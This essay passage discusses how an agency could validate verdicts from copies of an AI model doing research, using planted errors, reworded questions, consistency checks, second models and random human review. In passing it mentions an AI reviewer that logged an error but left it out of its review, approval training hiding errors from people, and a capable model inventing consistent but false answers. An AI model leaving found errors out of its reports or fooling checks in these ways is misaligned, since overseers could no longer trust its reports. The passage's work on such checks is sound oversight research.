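Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He classifies research by how people can evaluate it. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number went up, such as a model's score at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they can test hypotheses by experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because people could test its predictions. He thinks humanity has a much weaker record of evaluating conceptual research, because disagreements there tend to persist.

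Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith expects agents to be able to do that part first. They could then run large numbers of experiments on ways of evaluating the conceptual part. In an early example of the experimental part, by Chen and colleagues, copies of Claude searched for ways to train faults out of smaller models. The researchers hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents, and the agents' top-scoring methods improved results on the hidden benchmarks for all ten faults. But when agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so even research with a numerical score needs a test that the agents haven't seen.

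When nobody can grade the work, Carlsmith suggests testing how skill carries over from easier work. Researchers could train a model on problems of difficulty 1, test it on difficulty 2, and treat the result as evidence about difficulty 3. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly measure whether skill carries over to a task they can't evaluate. They recommend experiments similar to Carlsmith's, so the two sides differ mainly over how much confidence good results would justify.

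The agency has little besides arguments to help it answer the cod question, but it can still test the procedure it uses to choose between them.

### Similar questions with known answers

The agency should first run the whole procedure on questions that resemble its own but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that a specialist can mark but a layperson can't, and finished research that is too recent to be in the model's training data. The agency could look for fish stocks whose collapse went unexplained until a recent study found the cause. Older cases are less useful because the model may have memorized the answer.

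This test measures accuracy, including how often the copies agree on a wrong answer. It doesn't detect errors that arise only on questions nobody has settled.

### Planted errors

The agency can also put known errors into reports and count how many the procedure catches. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by deleting it. The best AI system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors, though Litvak didn't vary the temperature. Together, the systems found 93.

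The seven errors that all the systems missed were omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's statement that it reported every measure the researchers took, and no system asked about unreported measures. Detecting an omission requires knowing what should be there. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) found a similar weakness in four small models acting as judges, which passed 78% to 99% of mathematics solutions with a missing step. The largest judge flagged invented facts 29% of the time and missing steps only 5%. Some of those passes were reasonable, since the judge had to say whether the answer followed and could sometimes infer the missing step. But the detection rates for invented facts and missing steps differ enough that the agency should plant deletions and false additions separately.

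Catch rates also depend on the task. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best of several AI reviewers mentioned the planted error in only 27% of 115 papers. In some failures, the system had noted the error in its log but left it out of the review. *FLAWS* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 found flaws more often when asked to look for errors than when asked to review the paper. The wording of the request may therefore explain part of the difference from Litvak's results.

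A high catch rate means little without a count of false alarms. The eleven systems that Litvak lists made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments were right. The agency should therefore include some reports that experts have carefully checked and judged to be sound.

The agency can use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors remain. If the procedure catches 70% of planted errors of some type and finds seven real ones, there were probably about ten, so about three remain. If it catches only 10% and finds seven, there were probably about 70, so about 63 remain. Litvak proposes this kind of calculation but points out that it fails for types of error that no system catches. It also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody has established.

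Planted errors are often contradictions within a document. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), researchers changed numbers in abstracts to conflict with the results, reversed conclusions, and rewrote figure descriptions to contradict the figures. A reviewer can find such errors by comparing parts of the paper. But if everyone involved shares a false belief about cod, the report may contain no contradiction, and nobody will think to plant that belief as an error.

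### A new order and new wording

The agency should repeat the procedure with the candidate answers in a different order and the question in different words. If the verdict changes, it depended at least partly on the presentation. The agency should also run the original version several times to see how often the verdict changes by chance.

The agency should also remove any claim in the question that its documents don't support. Madiraju added invented facts to mathematics problems. When one problem included the invented fact that Jones was born in Ohio, a model correctly answered that it couldn't work out a total in dollars. When the invented fact was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model answered $42. Across four models, the share of responses stating that the problem couldn't be answered was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the invented fact could be used in a calculation. Madiraju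 notes that calculating from a premise the user supplied can be reasonable. But if the agency asks about the cod "after the trawler fleet doubled" and no record shows that it did, every copy may base its answer on the same unsupported claim.

These changes don't expose a wrong answer that the model gives however the agency asks.

### Logically linked questions

The answers to some questions must be consistent with each other, whatever the truth is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts against ten consistency rules before the outcomes were known. The table shows four of the rules, with invented forecasts that break them. F is the probability that the procedure gives, A is "the bay stays closed to fishing until 2030" and B is "cod return by 2035".

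| Check | Rule | Forecasts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(B) + F(not B) = 1 | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Consequence | F(return by 2030) ≤ F(return by 2035) | 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Conditional | F(A) × F(B if A) = F(A and B) | 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Expected evidence | F(B) = F(A) × F(B if A) + (1 − F(A)) × F(B if not A) | F(B) = 0.5, when the other forecasts (0.5, 0.6 and 0.2) imply 0.4 |

A different copy should answer each question, so that no copy can adjust its answer to fit the others. The answers will never match exactly, so the agency needs a measure of how serious a mismatch is. Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If *p* is the forecast for an event and *q* the forecast that it won't happen, the profit is

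−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues count as a failure, and for 0.5 and 0.7 it is about 0.04. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check more than half the time.

Some checks also helped predict accuracy. Forecasters that did badly on the conditional check tended to make larger errors, with correlations of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. The negation check did not reliably predict accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains some of the link.

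Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and expected-evidence checks, even though its answers carry no information. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment but didn't reliably become more accurate.

Consistency checks also can't detect an error that fits with everything else the copies believe. Suppose the model wrongly believes that cod can't breed in water above a certain temperature. Its copies will blame warming for the loss of the cod, predict that the fish won't return while the water stays warm, and explain losses in other bays the same way, and none of these answers will conflict. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a similar effect in training. When the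 errors in their training text were random, small models assigned 59% of the probability to right answers, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the models showed no preference for right answers.

Carlsmith also warns that the more capable a model is, the less its consistency shows that it is right. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi because few people could invent one, but a superintelligent suspect could.

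### A different model

Another model may not have the same false belief. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) points out that a model with a consistent but inaccurate picture of a subject can be good at sorting true statements from false ones when it wrote them itself, but worse when another model wrote them. The agency should therefore have a second model write some of the test questions and linked questions, as well as answer them.

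The agency has a reason to look further if the second model disagrees, but agreement may mean that both made the same mistake, since errors are often correlated even between models from different developers. Kuai and colleagues explain that models can inherit errors from shared training data or from training on one another's output, and that agreement alone doesn't show whether this happened or the models reasoned independently. Their audit needs questions with known answers. They found a link between models' shared errors and their readiness to accept each other's wrong answers. It also held on a separate mathematics test, with correlations of about 0.45, but that test had an answer key too.

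Other models can also look for errors in a report. In Litvak's test, the pooled findings of the general-purpose models included 91 of the 100 errors, 20 more than the best single system found. Only one model needs to find an error if a person can then confirm it.

### People reading a random share

Reviewers will probably look first at the verdicts on which copies disagreed. They should also read a random sample of the unanimous ones, because when all the copies make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to reveal it. The sample must be random because checking only the verdicts that look suspicious would reveal little about the rest.

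Suppose reviewers read 60 unanimous verdicts chosen at random and find no errors. If they would notice every error, the agency can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of its unanimous verdicts are wrong. If they would notice only half, the limit is about 10%. To find out how many they notice, the agency can add some verdicts it knows are wrong, without telling the reviewers which. The reviewers also shouldn't know how the copies voted.

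Expert reviewers miss major errors too, and *FLAWS* cites controlled studies in which they recommended accepting flawed papers. If Bowkis and colleagues are right about training on approval, the errors that remain will be the ones people are worst at noticing, so the reviewers' success with planted errors may overstate how well they catch the model's own. If the reviewers share a mistaken belief with the model, they will miss it no matter how many verdicts they read.

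### What a test score says about an open question

Suppose the agency finds 200 suitable questions with known answers, and the procedure gets 160 right. That is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5 percentage points. The procedure's accuracy on questions of this kind is therefore probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. With 2,000 questions the margin would be under 2 points, but the result would still apply only to questions like those in the test.

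Whether 80% is good enough depends on the consequences. If acting on a right verdict gains *G* and acting on a wrong one costs *L*, the agency should act only when the verdict is right with probability above

*L* / (*L* + *G*)

If a mistaken fishing ban would do twice as much harm as a justified one would do good, the agency should act only if the procedure's accuracy is above 67%. Its 80% accuracy on the test is above that limit, even at the low end of the margin of error. But if accuracy is 15 points lower on open questions, it falls to 65%, and the agency shouldn't act.

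The agency can't determine how large the gap is from the copies' agreement. Suppose the copies are unanimous on 60% of the test questions and 60% of the open ones. The table shows the test result and two possibilities for the open questions.

| Questions | Unanimous | Right when unanimous | Right when split | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 60% | 90% | 65% | 80% |
| Open, no shared false belief | 60% | 90% | 65% | 80% |
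| Open, shared false belief | 60% | 50% | 65% | 56% |

The agency would see the same votes in the last two rows, although the procedure clears the 67% limit in one and falls well short of it in the other. If unanimity were much rarer or more common than on the test, that would suggest the open questions differ from the test questions, but a similar rate of unanimity doesn't show that they are alike.

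The agency can roughly estimate the gap by applying Carlsmith's suggestion to its test questions. Suppose researchers settled 100 of them within a year and took at least a decade to settle the other 100. If the procedure gets 88 of the first group right and 72 of the second, it will probably do even worse on questions that nobody has settled. The agency can only guess how much worse, because accuracy could drop more sharply on those questions. Since an error of several points could change the decision, the agency should state the gap it assumed and how large a gap would reverse its conclusion.

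### When to accept a verdict, report the split or ask people

The agency can accept a verdict without further review if all of these hold:

- the procedure's accuracy on similar questions, after subtracting the margin of error and an assumed gap, is above the limit that the consequences set;
- the verdict stays the same when the order and wording change, and doesn't conflict with the answers to linked questions;
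- neither a second model nor a human reviewer has raised a serious objection that remains unanswered;
- if the verdict is wrong, the agency will find out in time to reverse the decision.

The last condition matters most, because no test on known questions can rule out a large gap. If a procedure chooses the wrong place to sample water next month, people will soon notice, and the mistake will do little harm. A decision to release a more capable AI model may be irreversible, so no test score justifies letting a procedure make that decision alone.

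If the copies still disagree after the question is reworded and none has evidence that settles the matter, the agency should report the disagreement, give the best evidence for each answer, and state what further evidence would decide between them. It shouldn't report six votes out of ten as a 60% probability unless tests on similar questions show that answers with six votes are right about 60% of the time.

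A question should go to people when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, when the procedure contradicts itself on linked questions, when the question is unlike anything in the test, or when the verdict concerns the safety or replacement of the model that gives it. People may judge a hard question no better than the copies do, but they can commission new measurements, postpone the decision or choose an action that does little harm whichever answer is right.

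The votes on the cod question split six, three and one, so no explanation qualifies for acceptance. The agency should report all three explanations and send the survey to a specialist in fish diseases, who can say whether an outbreak of that size could have emptied the bay.
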